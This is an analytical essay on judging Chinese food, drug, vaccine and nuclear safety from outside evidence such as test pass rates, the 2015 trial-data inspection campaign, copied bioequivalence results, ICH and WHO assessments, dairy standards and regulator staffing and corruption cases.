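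By 1 December 2008 the health ministry had screened 22.4 million children and counted 294,000 affected, 51,900 of them hospitalised, and six deaths. Many of the children with stones had no symptoms, so a count of those whose parents sought treatment would have been much lower. Official tests had passed Sanlu's powder for years, but researchers found melamine in 93% of 40 samples collected at random from children's homes. The median concentration was 1,900 milligrams per kilogram, enough to raise the apparent protein content by about 0.8 percentage points.

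### What a 97% pass rate measures

The failure rate in official food tests was 2.61% in the first half of 2025 (FoodNavigator-Asia, *Pesticide residues dominate China’s latest food safety findings*, 2025) and 2.22% in the first half of 2026 (李, *2026年上半年食品安全抽检出炉！18类食品合格率品质提升*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, regulators tested 2.184 million batches and 2.46% failed (法治网, *2026年第三季度全国市场监管部门食品安全监督抽检合格率97.54%*, 2026).

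The pass rate of about 97.5% applies only to the food that inspectors sampled, and they do not sample at random. 每经网's *一季度全国市场监管部门完成食品安全监督抽检586127批次* (2026) described the sampling as "problem-oriented", which should mean that inspectors take more samples where they expect trouble. Food in general would then pass more often than the sampled food, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

Local reports show how much the choice of samples can change the failure rate. For 2025, the market regulator in Miluo, a small city in Hunan province, reported an overall failure rate of 3.24% across 1,606 batches. None of the 60 batches failed in a programme that let consumers choose what to test, while 16 of 255 (6.27%) failed in a special campaign on school food.

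The same problem appears on a larger scale in Shanghai's market regulator's figures for the third quarter of 2025, when 965 of 44,814 samples failed, or 2.15%. Restaurant food and farm produce made up 60% of the samples and failed at a rate of 3.16%, compared with 0.68% for everything else. The overall failure rate would have been 1.67% if those two categories had made up 40% of the samples, and 2.66% if they had made up 80%. Shanghai could therefore have reported a pass rate anywhere from 97.3% to 98.3% for the same food by changing the mix of samples.

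Pass rates are also weak evidence when few samples are tested. All six of Shanghai's infant formula samples passed, but even if 39% of the formula on sale had been bad, six random samples would all have passed about one time in twenty.

Changes over time can also mislead. FoodNavigator-Asia gives the failure rate for eggs as 0.15% in the second half of 2024 and 2.41% in the first half of 2025, and calls the increase worrying. Egg safety is unlikely to have worsened sixteenfold in six months. The earlier figure may cover processed egg products and the later one fresh eggs, which Chinese tables list separately, or inspectors may have begun testing for another drug residue.

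Comparing the agriculture ministry's results with the market regulator's provides a limited check. 王 and 李 (2025), in *今年第三季度国家农产品质量例行监测合格率为97.6%*, reported that 97.6% of the ministry's 7,559 samples passed, which is close to the market regulator's overall rate. The two rates are similar by coincidence, because they cover different products and the ministry tests only farm produce. For vegetables alone, the ministry's failure rate was 2.3%, while the market regulator's was 4.82% in the first half of that year. The agencies may sample at different points between farm and shop, or test for different pesticides.

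Laboratories also make mistakes. In 2025 the national regulator assessed the competence of testing laboratories in food and other fields, and 94.8% of the assessments ended in a pass, according to GMT8 Press. If food laboratories missed a fifth of bad samples and never failed a good one, the published 2.46% failure rate for the third quarter of 2026 would mean a true rate of about 3.1% among the batches sampled. That error matters less than the choice of samples, and both matter less than a hazard for which nobody tests. Only 0.14% of dairy samples failed in the first half of 2026, which is reassuring about the hazards on the inspectors' list, now including melamine, but is no evidence about an adulterant that nobody has thought of yet.

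The figures are more useful for comparing foods that inspectors sample and test in much the same way. Fruit and vegetables fail at around 5% and processed grain at 0.35%, a gap that has lasted through several reports and is probably real. Individual failures can be more informative than the average. In 2016 the state's laboratories passed 3,949 of the 3,950 vaccine batches they examined before sale, according to the national drug-testing institute, 中检院 (2017). The one failure was a batch of Changchun Changsheng's combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, whose whooping cough component failed its strength test. In July 2018 inspectors caught the company falsifying production records for its rabies vaccine. The failed batch was not enough to predict this, but it was a good reason to inspect Changsheng despite the overall pass rate of 99.97%.

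### One campaign, four percentages

A drug regulator normally sees a summary of a clinical trial, while the original records stay with the company, the hospital and any contractor that ran the study. On 22 July 2015 the CFDA ordered the applicants behind 1,622 pending drug applications to compare the two. *关于开展药物临床试验数据自查核查工作的公告* (2015) told them to check whether the final database matched the original records, whether software was in place to log changes on laboratory instruments, and whether the listed subjects had taken part.

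Applicants could withdraw if they found problems. Those that did not withdraw and then failed an inspection faced a three-year ban on all their applications, according to *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion*, a study of trial costs. CFDI's *CFDA issues the Announcement of the Registration Application of Self-examination and Inspection* (2017), a notice for a later batch, said the regulator would not pursue applicants that withdrew in time but would publish their names.

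CFDI's *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016), from the regulator's inspection centre, makes it possible to follow the response. By late August 2015 applicants had withdrawn 317 applications. On 11 November the CFDA announced its first rejections, of 11 drugs. Between 26 November and 20 January it announced 805 more withdrawals. The trials were the same ones that applicants had vouched for in August, so the rush probably owed more to fear of inspectors than to new discoveries. From March 2016 CFDI also published the names of drugs about ten working days before inspecting them. Of 37 drugs on the first three lists, applicants withdrew 12, although these were firms that had already sat through the winter's rejections. (The centre's own table gives the withdrawals from the second list, 8 of 20, as 25%. They were 40%.)

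Inspectors found some records that could not be true, and CFDI called some of the falsifications "horrifying". One person had signed a hospital's temperature log from January 2008 but had started work there in August. Laboratory results were dated April to July 2010, but the machine that produced them had a factory certificate dated March 2011. In one kind of fraud, researchers tested the generic against itself and reported that it was equivalent to the original.

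Shanghai Daily's *30 new drugs rejected on falsified data* gives the regulator's totals. The CFDA exempted 193 of the 1,622 applications because they needed no trials, leaving 1,429. Applicants withdrew 1,193 of these. By the end of September 2016 inspectors had verified 117, of which the CFDA rejected 30 over problems with authenticity. Those 30 were 1.8% of all applications, 2.1% of those not exempted, 12.7% of those neither exempted nor withdrawn, and 25.6% of those verified.

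| Percentage | Calculation | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 ÷ 1,429 | Rejections, as a share of applications that needed trial data |
| 26% | 30 ÷ 117 | Rejections, as a share of applications inspected |
| 74% | 1,193 ÷ 1,622 | Withdrawals, as a share of the original list |
| 83% | 1,193 ÷ 1,429 | Withdrawals, as a share of applications that needed trial data |

The press mostly used a fifth figure, about 80%. GaBI Online's *China’s CFDA rejects more than 80% of drug applications* (2016) explains that an earlier count had 1,184 applications withdrawn or rejected, which was 73% of the list, or 81% after removing the 165 drugs then counted as exempt. Its headline describes all of these applications as rejected. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Over 1,000 Chinese NDAs rejected* (2016) reported that 81% of the applications contained fraudulent data. According to Fassbender's *CFDA: reports of clinical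 trial data fraud 'not fact based'*, Radio Free Asia was the first to report that about 80% of Chinese trial data were fraudulent.

The CFDA objected that firms had withdrawn applications for several reasons. Some trials had broken good clinical practice rules, some had incomplete or untraceable records, and some had untruthful data, part of which might be deliberate fraud. It was right that a withdrawal is not a finding of fraud, but its preferred figure of 2% is misleadingly low because the denominator includes more than 1,300 applications that no inspector had checked.

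The 26% is not a fair compromise, because the inspected trials were not a representative sample. In an interview, *从源头保障药品安全性和有效性* (2015), the regulator's deputy head Wu Zhen said that the first two batches of inspections went to bioequivalence trials (which compare a generic with the original drug) whose authenticity was already in doubt. Those batches produced 24 of the 30 rejections. By June 2016, CFDI had inspected 35 bioequivalence trials and the CFDA had rejected 26 applications based on such trials, compared with 4 rejections from 33 larger trials in patients. Over the summer, the number of trials inspected grew from 68 to 117, while the number of rejections stayed at 30. On the other hand, applicants with the worst data had a strong reason to withdraw before inspectors arrived, which would make the inspected trials more reliable than the rest.

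Without further assumptions, the campaign's figures give only very wide bounds on the share of applications with inauthentic data. The lower bound is 2%, the 30 of 1,429 applications whose data the regulator judged inauthentic. The upper bound is 94%, or 1,342 applications, which adds all 1,193 withdrawn applications and the 119 that were neither withdrawn nor inspected. Fierce Pharma's *CFDA disputes claim that 80% of Chinese trials faked data* reports that some industry observers had guessed beforehand that up to half of applications might contain forged data. The campaign's figures neither confirm nor exclude that.

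The definition of fraud was also changing. A draft rule from August 2016 treated it as forgery to hide some trial data or not present the complete set, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. An analyst using that definition would find more forgery in the same files than one who counted only invented patients.

The withdrawals suggest that many trials lacked sound records. Suppose, using invented figures, that under these rules 95% of applicants with forged data would withdraw, along with 70% of those with honest but badly documented trials and 10% of those with sound records. A withdrawal would then favor forgery over sloppiness by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, but it would favor forgery over sound records by 9.5 and sloppiness over sound records by 7. Applicants withdrew more than four-fifths of the applications that needed trial data, although they could have shown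 inspectors the original records. Most of those applications probably rested on trials that would have failed a careful audit, whatever the reason.

Foreign regulators' records allow a rough comparison. Japan's drug agency excluded some subjects' data for breaches of good clinical practice in 33 of the 985 applications (3.4%) it inspected between 2007 and 2017, according to *A descriptive research*. The European Medicines Agency told Fassbender that it had coordinated 12 inspections of Chinese trials since 2000 and had reported critical findings in one. Those trials supported applications to sell in Europe, so they were probably among the better ones in China. They are a poor guide to trials of the domestic generics that dominated the CFDA's list.

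### Identical results in January 2025

In a bioequivalence trial, a company gives volunteers the generic and the original at different times and measures how much of the drug reaches their blood. A generic normally passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original lies within 80% to 125% for both peak concentration and total exposure over time. By early 2025, China had approved 1,988 generics through its programme of such evaluations. Many were sold through a state bulk-buying scheme that awards contracts to the lowest bidders.

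That January a political adviser in Shanghai publicly complained of "anesthetics that don't sedate". On 24 January a doctor, Xia Zhimin, published an article showing that some results in the regulator's online database were identical when they should have differed. *Doctors question reliability of China-made drugs*, from the newsletter RealTime Mandarin, reports that for three widely used medicines the figures for the generic and the original matched to the second decimal place, which doctors compared to a whole class handing in the same exam answers, including the essays.

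If a trial reports an average peak concentration of 52.37 with a standard error of 5%, or about 2.6, the chance that an independent trial of an equivalent drug gives the same number to two decimals is roughly 1 in 900. One match would prove little, because 1,988 drugs make almost two million pairs, and a search of them all would find coincidences. But if four independent figures all match, the chance falls to about 1 in 700 billion. The true odds are less extreme, because figures from one trial are not fully independent and a generic and its original share the same volunteers. Still, repeated exact matches almost certainly mean that somebody copied figures.

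It is still unclear who copied the data, or when. The regulator, by then called the NMPA, took the data offline and blamed editing errors in entries it had published in 2019 and 2021. Xia's article disappeared from the Chinese internet. The data came back on 10 February, supposedly corrected.

Caixin's *Discrepancies Persist in Generic Drug Approval Data Despite Regulator’s Efforts* (2025) reported that a blogger soon found mismatched confidence intervals for four generics in the restored data. One manufacturer, Hainan General Sanyo, confirmed that the published interval differed from the one it had submitted. Its staff had not noticed because they had little use for the database after approval. Caixin also reported identical results for two unrelated products, an antibiotic and a hepatitis B drug. The same contractor had managed both trials. The people involved blamed an outdated template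 and said they were correcting the matter with a journal.

These discoveries make the regulator's explanation more believable, since Sanyo's case shows that errors did occur between submission and publication. The trials could still be fabricated, because a company that copies another's results also produces duplicates. Outsiders have seen only summary figures, which are not enough to distinguish a typing mistake from a fabricated study. The volunteers' individual blood measurements could be enough, but the regulator has not published them. The errors also stayed in a public database for years, which suggests that few people were reading it.

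The National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs the bulk buying, sent a team to Shanghai and defended the drugs. *Study says generic drugs are as effective as branded ones* (Wang, 2025) reports the team's findings. A study at the city's Ruijin Hospital had found a generic version of the blood-pressure drug Norvasc as safe and effective as the original. Anaesthetists said the generic anaesthetics worked, and a review at the same hospital found no significant change in doses after the switch. The team's best point was that the laxative the scheme chose in December, a bowel-cleansing solution, had not yet reached public hospitals, so nobody could have seen it fail there. But a study of one drug at one hospital is weak evidence about nearly two thousand drugs, and the agency was judging its own purchasing scheme. Even if patients did well on a drug, its trial data may not have been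 genuine.

In December 2025 the regulator tightened its review of generic drugs. Lin (2025), in *China Rejects Over 100 Generic Drug Applications Following New Review Standards*, counted 102 rejections by 19 December, twice as many as in the whole of November, after a draft standard required reviewers to reject deficient applications without further discussion. The listed deficiencies include inadequate bioequivalence studies and faulty statistics. Industry insiders said the aim was to reduce a glut, and more than 60 firms already had approval for one common blood-pressure tablet, so the 102 rejections, like the withdrawals of 2015, are not a count of frauds.

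### Checks that need no access

Too little variation is a warning sign in any set of official figures. Suppose a city tests 2,000 food samples a quarter and the true failure rate is a steady 2.5%. Chance alone should move the published rate by about 0.35 percentage points either way in a typical quarter. The odds against the city reporting rates between 2.4% and 2.6% for eight quarters in a row are more than 20,000 to 1. If this happens, inspectors may have invented the results, or they may stop looking once they have found the expected number of failures, and in either case the published rate doesn't measure the true one.

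Readers can also check whether published figures agree with each other. A bioequivalence confidence interval is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the estimated ratio should equal the square root of the product of the interval's limits. For an interval of 90% to 110%, that is √(0.90 × 1.10), or 99.5%. If the table gives 104%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

Both checks catch only careless fabricators, because careful ones would add some random variation. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of fabricated data sets and 2% of genuine ones contain a suspicious duplicate. Finding one would multiply the odds of fabrication by 10. Finding none would multiply them by 0.82 (0.8 ÷ 0.98), so the absence of duplicates is only weak evidence that the data are genuine.

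Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the melamine in milk, because the nitrogen readings were accurate. An analyst had to ask what besides protein could produce a good reading, and that question is just as useful for a state laboratory's certificate on an AI model. For generic drugs, a bioequivalence trial measures the tablets a company made for that trial, sometimes years before it won a contract at a much lower price and had a reason to buy cheaper ingredients. Even flawless trial data would therefore only partly answer the Shanghai doctors' complaint. Testing the content and dissolution of tablets bought from ordinary pharmacies would come closer to answering it.

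## Adoption of international standards

Test results describe particular batches and trials. A government that adopts an international standard appears to make a broader promise, that a whole industry will work as careful industries do elsewhere. Outsiders can easily see the adoption, but it does not show that the industry follows the standard.

After a government announces that it will adopt an international standard, four steps lead to a change in factory practice. First, the authorities adopt the text, which can mean little more than translating it. Second, they make it binding, with a start date and a penalty for firms that don't comply. Third, inspectors check compliance. Fourth, if all goes well, firms work differently even on days when no inspector comes.

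| Step | Evidence an outsider can get | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the text | Announcements, translations, membership of a standards body | Whether any firm has to follow it |
| Make it binding | A law or regulation with a start date and penalties | Whether anyone checks |
| Check compliance | Inspection findings, refused applications, outside assessments of the regulator | Whether inspectors saw the real records |
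| Change practice | Unannounced visits, whistleblowers, tests on products bought in shops | Whether the cases found are typical |

A country that completes the first two steps and neglects the others complies only on paper. China already had a code of good clinical practice in 2015, when applicants withdrew most of their drug applications ahead of inspections.

### Joining the drug-standards body

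The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes technical guidelines for testing and making medicines, so that a company can use the same studies to apply for approval in several countries. American, European and Japanese regulators founded it with the drug industry in 1990. China joined in June 2017 as its eighth member, according to GaBI's *China adopts ICH guidelines and collaborates with UK* (2018).

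DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights*, from a drug-industry conference, explains that a regulator must implement the Tier 1 guidelines once it becomes a member and the Tier 2 guidelines within five years. The three Tier 1 guidelines cover the stability of medicines in storage, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials. China had fully implemented all three as of May 2021. Its deadline for Tier 2, which mostly concerns the reporting of side effects and the layout of applications, was June 2022.

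The CFDA, as China's drug regulator was then called, adopted five ICH guidelines from February 2018, eight months after joining the ICH. They covered side-effect reports and application formats. Such rules are the easiest to verify, since a reviewer can see at once whether a file has the right layout. The clinical trial guideline matters more for safety but is much harder to verify, because trials take place in hospitals that the reviewer may never visit.

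ICH commissions surveys to find out how far its members have implemented the guidelines they agreed to. The European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements* says only that members "are expected to implement" them. In the 2024 survey, 19 regulators declared how far they had implemented the guidelines, and 26 drug companies gave their own impressions, according to GMP Publishing's *ICH*. The two sets of answers mostly agreed. The 26 companies were 70% of those asked, so about eleven did not reply.

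*ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported that the survey was meant to show which newer members were eligible to stand for election to ICH's management committee, so a poor result could be embarrassing. China's regulator already had a seat, which it won at a meeting in Kobe (RAPS, *ICH Advances Guidance, Adds New Members*). But the companies surveyed were judging the regulator's rules and how it applied them. A multinational that finds Chinese reviewers following ICH guidelines on its own applications has learned nothing about practice at a small generics firm in Henan.

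DIA Global Forum reports that 69 experts from China's drug regulator took part in 1,026 teleconferences of ICH working groups between August 2018 and May 2021, about 30 a month. A government that wanted only the title of member could have sent fewer people. But the meetings also gave China a say in the guidelines, so even a regulator with weak inspections at home would have had a reason to attend.

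The World Health Organization (WHO) once used ICH membership as a mark of quality. International buyers of medicines relied on its label "stringent regulatory authority", which depended on belonging to ICH. After ICH reformed in 2015 and began admitting many more regulators, WHO proposed to change the definition (Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*). *Implementing the WHO-listed authority framework* (Salvati, 2024), a presentation by a WHO official, gives the reform as a reason for replacing the label, whose criteria rested on membership before 2015. Membership had been a good sign of quality while ICH was small and its members had long-established regulators. An analyst who gave membership the same weight after the expansion would have overrated every new member, including China.

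China's drug regulator has announced that every drug trial begun after 31 March 2026 must comply with E6(R3), the latest ICH guideline on good clinical practice, according to Freyr, a regulatory consultancy. Inspectors can therefore ask for the records the guideline requires from any trial begun after that date. If the regulator had adopted the guideline without a date, inspectors would have had no requirement to enforce.

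### The WHO's verdict on the vaccine regulator

WHO goes further than ICH because its own experts score the regulator. They assessed China's regulation of vaccines in December 2010, and China announced in March 2011 that it had passed. In April 2014, a second team rated seven functions, including licensing, monitoring of side effects after vaccination, oversight of clinical trials, and lot release, in which a state laboratory clears each batch before sale. The regulator said it had scored high on all seven, according to China's National Health Commission's *China Food and Drug body passes WHO evaluation* (2014).

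Margaret Chan, then head of WHO, said that as a result WHO was "confident in the quality, safety and effectiveness of vaccines" made in China. She was drawing a conclusion about factories from a finding about their regulator. WHO's own purchasing rules required more. WHO (2014) explained in the same announcement that the regulator's pass only made Chinese manufacturers eligible to apply for prequalification, a separate assessment of a specific product. A vaccine must be prequalified before UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, can buy it with money from Gavi, the international vaccine fund.

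The discovery in July 2018 that Changchun Changsheng had falsified rabies vaccine records tested Chan's confidence. Investigators from the State Council, China's cabinet, later found violations from as early as April 2014 (SHINE's *China reveals investigation on defective human rabies vaccine*), the month of WHO's assessment.

The company had blended different batches of vaccine fluid, used expired fluid and falsified dates. It did this to cut costs and raise its production success rate, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Vaccine maker faked records to boost production, says Chinese gov't* (2018). Investigators seized 1,138 pages of documents and found forged records on the company's computers. Reuters, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the company had systematically fabricated production and testing records to avoid scrutiny.

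Those records explain how a well-rated regulator could miss the fraud. Lot release had covered all vaccines in China since 2006, and it was one of the seven functions WHO's team examined. It includes a review of documents that the manufacturer supplies. A competent office reading forged papers will approve the batch, and an assessor who then checks the office's procedures will find them in order. The assessors were evaluating the regulator, and none of the seven functions required them to compare Changsheng's production log with what its workers had done. The rabies vaccine was also not among the Chinese products that WHO had prequalified.

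An unannounced inspection after a tip-off exposed the company (China Daily's *Vaccine producer under investigation* (2018)). On 25 July WHO (2018) defended its earlier verdict, noting that China had met its criteria in 2010 and 2014. It said that detection by an unannounced inspection showed that the system of checks was working, and that the authorities had withheld all the vaccines involved before they could reach patients. This last reassurance was premature, because the authorities began recalling rabies vaccine in China and abroad once investigators had traced the violations back to 2014.

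WHO's defence was partly right, because the existence of one fraudulent company is almost no evidence against a regulator. In an invented example, 5% of vaccine makers falsify records under a good regulator and 20% under a poor one. If a country has 40 vaccine makers, the chance that at least one is falsifying records is 87% under the good regulator and nearly 100% under the poor one.

The length of the fraud is stronger evidence. Suppose inspectors visit each plant once a year. A firm that falsifies its records will get through four visits undetected about 6% of the time if each visit has a 50% chance of catching it, and 41% of the time if the chance is 20%. Four years of undetected fraud would then be about 6.5 times as likely under the weaker inspectorate. The real ratio is probably lower, because long frauds make bigger scandals and outsiders hear less about the ones that inspectors stop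 early. Still, the tip-off matters, because WHO counted the inspection as a success of the system even though the inspectors went because somebody had told them where to look.

### A stricter benchmark

WHO began overhauling its assessment tools in 2015 and published the final version of a new one, the Global Benchmarking Tool, in 2021, with more measures and stricter standards, China Daily reported. *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)*, from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), lists the nine areas the tool scores: the national regulatory system as a whole, marketing authorisation, monitoring of side effects, market surveillance, licensing of establishments, inspection, laboratory testing, oversight of clinical trials and lot release. Each area has many sub-indicators, and assessors use a fact sheet for each sub-indicator so that different teams score consistently (PAHO's *New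 revision of WHO Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT)*). The result is a maturity level from 1, where some elements of a system exist, to 4, the most advanced.

China reached level 3 for vaccines in August 2022, which WHO (2022) described as a "stable, well-functioning and integrated" system. WHO's experts had also benchmarked the regulator in 2019 and 2021, and in 2022 they noted that it had dealt with their recommendations from those rounds and from 2014. The 2022 result is better evidence than the 2014 pass that Chan celebrated, because the 2014 pass came with problems still to fix and the 2022 one followed at least two rounds of criticism and correction.

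The levels are hard to compare over time. WHO's *Strengthening China's medical products regulatory system* puts the 2014 result at level 3 as well, but the assessors used an older tool then. The two results therefore do not show eight years without progress.

The new tool still measures the regulator. It covers inspection, so a team can ask how inspectors choose plants and follow up on what they find, but a company that keeps a second set of books could still go undetected. WHO also has an interest in the result. It said in 2018 that it had been helping the Chinese regulator improve for nearly 20 years, and in 2022 it welcomed the result partly because it would help the world's vaccine supply.

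To become a WHO Listed Authority, which replaces the old "stringent" label, a regulator must pass a performance evaluation as well as the benchmarking (WHO (2025)). China's regulator was still discussing that evaluation with WHO in May 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Huangguo meets with Martin Taylor* (2026).

### Milk standards that got looser

The international reference for food is the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of standards that governments negotiate under WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. China participates actively. In the book edited by Lepeintre and Sun, a former chair of the Codex commission praises China's engagement. One of the book's contributors, a scientist at China's food risk assessment centre, chaired the Codex committee on additives.

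Chinese and Codex standards agree on some of the figures that matter most. China's 2010 standard for infant formula set the same protein range for cow's-milk formula as Codex, 0.45 to 0.70 grams per 100 kilojoules. In October 2008, China limited melamine, the chemical in that year's milk scandal, to 1 milligram per kilogram of infant formula. Codex agreed on the same limit for powdered formula in 2010.

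The same set of Chinese dairy standards loosened the requirements for raw milk, the milk that farmers sell to dairies. The 2010 standard lowered the minimum protein content from 2.95% to 2.8% and raised the bacteria limit from 500,000 to 2 million per millilitre, which is 20 times the European Union's limit. Codex sets no figure for either, so an analyst who scored China by how many of its limits matched Codex would have missed the loosening.

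The small change in protein affects how much water can be added to milk. A kilogram of milk with 3.2% protein can take 85 grams of added water before it falls below 2.95%, and 143 grams before it falls below 2.8%. A fourfold rise in bacteria is two more doublings, which can happen in warm milk in an hour or two.

Critics, some of them from the dairy trade, accused the largest processors of capturing the drafting. These processors had a motive to want a lax standard, because much of their business was long-life milk. They sterilised it at high temperature, so they could buy dirtier raw milk than companies that sold fresh pasteurised milk. Defenders of the standard replied that many small farmers could not reach 2.95% protein, particularly in summer, and that a minimum they could not meet honestly would tempt them to cheat. After the melamine scandal, this was a serious argument for a lower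 protein minimum, but it is a weaker argument for a looser limit on bacteria. Bacterial counts depend mainly on clean equipment and quick cooling, which farmers can improve if somebody pays for it.

Both accounts imply that the government fitted the limits to the industry it had, whether to give big companies the rule they wanted, as the critics say, or to set a level the poorest farms could meet, as the defenders say. The change is more useful evidence than the matching infant formula figures, because a government that publishes a looser limit soon after a national scandal is admitting something about its farms that it would rather not publicize. Outsiders should therefore compare each new standard with the one it replaced as well as with Codex.

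### A nuclear law that came late

China's legislature adopted the Nuclear Safety Law on 1 September 2017, and it took effect on 1 January 2018. The IAEA had made such a law a priority seven years earlier. According to the legal news site Conventus Law, the only law on nuclear safety before 2018 was one on radioactive pollution.

China had no nuclear safety law in 2016, but its nuclear regulator had been licensing reactors since the 1980s under State Council regulations, using technical codes adapted from the IAEA's. Operators already had binding requirements for design, siting and operation. In the earlier example of likelihood ratios, a missing safety law halved the odds that a system was well run. Applying that figure to China would have been a mistake, because it is based on the assumption that a country without the law also lacks the rules. A statute does, however, outrank a regulation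 in Chinese law, and it can give the regulator firmer authority over powerful state companies.

The clean operating record fits this reading. It is too short to prove that practice was good, but it makes it less likely that the seven-year delay reflected a dangerous industry. Formal law can lag behind practice. In the nuclear case, the four steps happened partly in reverse order, and checks on operators were in place decades before the statute.

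China's nuclear accident record was already clean when the Nuclear Safety Law came into force in 2018, so the law's effect is easier to look for in what it added. One of its eight chapters covers information disclosure and public participation. Without entering a plant, an outsider can compare what operators and the regulator published before 2018 with what they have published since.

### When adoption is informative

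Adopting an international standard is strong evidence of good safety practice when adoption is burdensome, when outsiders check it, and when the standard is specific enough for a firm to fail. WHO prequalification of a vaccine meets all three conditions. The manufacturer must submit a specific product to WHO's scrutiny, which is riskier for a careless manufacturer than a careful one. Chinese firms became eligible to apply in 2011, and WHO announced the first success, for a Japanese encephalitis vaccine, in 2013. That success is good evidence about one product and its maker, but weak evidence about other Chinese vaccines.

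ICH membership takes staff time, but about as much for a lax regulator as for a strict one, and ICH's surveys start from regulators' own reports. Membership therefore deserves a likelihood ratio only a little above 1. WHO's 2022 rating deserves a higher one because outsiders did the scoring and had earlier sent the regulator back to improve. The raw milk standard set numerical limits that any laboratory could test, but the government had chosen limits that farms could already meet.

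How hard a standard is to adopt depends on who would lose by it. A strict rule may require no change from a country's large firms if they all meet it already, while a milder rule that would close a tenth of the country's factories takes some resolve to enforce. So before giving credit for an adoption, an analyst should find out how many domestic firms failed the standard on the day it took effect, and what happened to them. If none failed, the standard may only describe what firms were already doing. If many failed and all stayed open, it is probably not being enforced. The wording matters as much, whether the standard covers milk or AI, because no inspector can show that a company has failed to "strengthen risk management".

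## Signs from the regulator itself: independence, staffing and punishment

Even a standard that firms can fail needs a regulator to enforce it. Chinese regulators publish little about how they inspect, but outsiders can often find out who appoints and funds a regulator, how many people it employs, what rank its head holds, how often the government reorganises it and whom the state punishes when things go wrong. Each of these affects what a regulator can find or has reason to overlook. They are only indirect evidence of what happens in factories, so they need to be tested against cases where outsiders later learned what the factories were doing.

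### Who the regulator depends on

An official who owes his career to an industry will find it hard to close its factories. Zheng Xiaoyu, the first head of the SFDA, the drug agency set up in 1998, had risen from technician to managing director of a state-owned drug company in Hangzhou. He then lobbied to run the State Pharmaceutical Administration, which looked after the state's drug companies. Yang (2013), in *Regulatory Learning and Its Discontents in China*, reports that friends in the industry paid for the lobbying. When the government merged that body with the health ministry's drug bureau to form the SFDA, Zheng outranked the bureau's head and got the top job. He oversaw drug approvals himself and put two of his former secretaries in charge of registering drugs and medical devices.

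The new agency's founders modeled it on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it drew reviewers at random from a pool of 591 outside experts to guard against bribery. One of those experts later said that a panel met in a hotel and read the company's papers without visiting its factory, and that officials who disliked the panel's opinion could ignore it or ask someone else. An outsider who gave the agency credit for the panels should also have asked who could overrule them.

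Food inspectors depend on industry in a more ordinary way, because many work for local governments that want the jobs and investment food companies bring. *China's food-safety governance system* cites a 2019 review by Liu, Mutukumira and Chen that calls collusion between local governments and companies "a rational choice" under these incentives. The known cases fit this explanation. Sanlu's local government knew about the melamine for weeks before the province did, and an inspector in Tianshui took shopping cards from the kindergarten's investor.

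Rank matters because Chinese officials can seldom give orders to people of equal or higher standing. The SFDA ranked below the ministries, and Yang reports a belief that Zheng rushed his reforms partly to win promotion for the agency and himself. If so, low rank did harm by making him hurry. The agency gained ministerial rank in 2013 and two years later frightened companies into withdrawing most of their drug applications. That fits the theory that rank helps, but by then the agency also had a reforming commissioner, Bi Jingquan. Pink Sheet's *Fast And Furious* dates a new era of Chinese drug regulation from one of his speeches.

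### Four minutes per drug

Staff numbers become useful evidence when compared with the workload. The SFDA's headquarters had an authorised staff of 120, plus temporary and borrowed workers. Before 1998, provinces had approved drugs under their own, often laxer, standards, and Zheng set out to check those approvals against national standards. The office in charge of this had fewer than 20 people. In one three-month period the agency certified 147,900 local approvals as meeting the national standard. Twenty people working eight-hour days would have had about four minutes for each.

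Nobody can review the evidence for a medicine in four minutes, so the checking must have been nominal. Some companies got approval using faked data and bribes. A firm in Jilin province used bribes to get back-dated local approvals, then converted them into more than 200 national ones without doing any research on the drugs. After Zheng's fall, an official in the drug registration bureau said that some 150,000 old approvals, most of those in force, lacked adequate data.

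In 2002 the FDA's drug centre, with more than 1,700 staff, approved 399 new and generic drugs, or about one for every four employees. In 2006 the SFDA approved 7,761 drugs for production. Even with ten times its authorised headquarters staff, all working only on approvals, it would have approved six or seven drugs per person. Most of the Chinese products were versions of drugs already tested abroad, which made quick approval less reckless than it sounds, though a badly run factory can still make a known drug.

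### What an execution proves

A court convicted Zheng on 29 May 2007 of taking 6.5 million yuan in bribes and failing to ensure drug safety, and the state executed him on 10 July, according to BMJ's *In Brief* (2007). Taipei Times (2007) reported that his agency had approved six medicines that turned out to be fake, and that one antibiotic had killed at least ten people. The newspaper called the execution the strongest signal yet that Beijing was serious about product safety.

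The execution of the agency's head is strong evidence that the agency had been corrupt, since governments rarely execute the heads of honest agencies. It is much weaker evidence that the agency had improved. China was in a product safety crisis, and a government might make an example of one man whether or not it meant to change anything else. If 60% of governments that went on to reform would have executed him, and 40% of governments that did not reform would have done the same, the likelihood ratio in favor of reform is only 1.5.

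Officials considering a bribe weigh the chance of getting caught as well as the penalty, and under Zheng that chance was small. Gao Chun, a pharmaceutical researcher, visited the agency and its predecessor 35 times between 1995 and 2003 to report fraud, then sued the agency for doing nothing, but the court decided that it had no jurisdiction. Zhang Zhijian spent about ten months in custody for damaging a company's reputation after he reposted an essay in 2006 about its corrupt dealings with SFDA officials. The lawsuit was a better warning than Zheng's execution because it came two years before he retired.

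The Communist Party had its own watchdog in the agency's leadership, but he had been there too long to act as an outsider. In March 2006 the Party replaced him with Qu Shuhui, who came from the Supreme People's Court and answered mainly to the Party's central discipline commission. Her team received 886 letters and visits from informers in the first half of that year. Her appointment is better evidence of reform than the execution, because it raised the chance of catching corrupt officials in the future.

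Yang also credits the agency with learning other lessons. The central government budgeted about 2.85 billion yuan for food and drug regulation over the eight years to 2005 and 3.7 billion for the next two years, so average yearly funding rose about fivefold. By the end of 2007 the agency had sent about 1,300 inspectors to work inside high-risk factories, and it rotated them every two years so that firms could not win them over.

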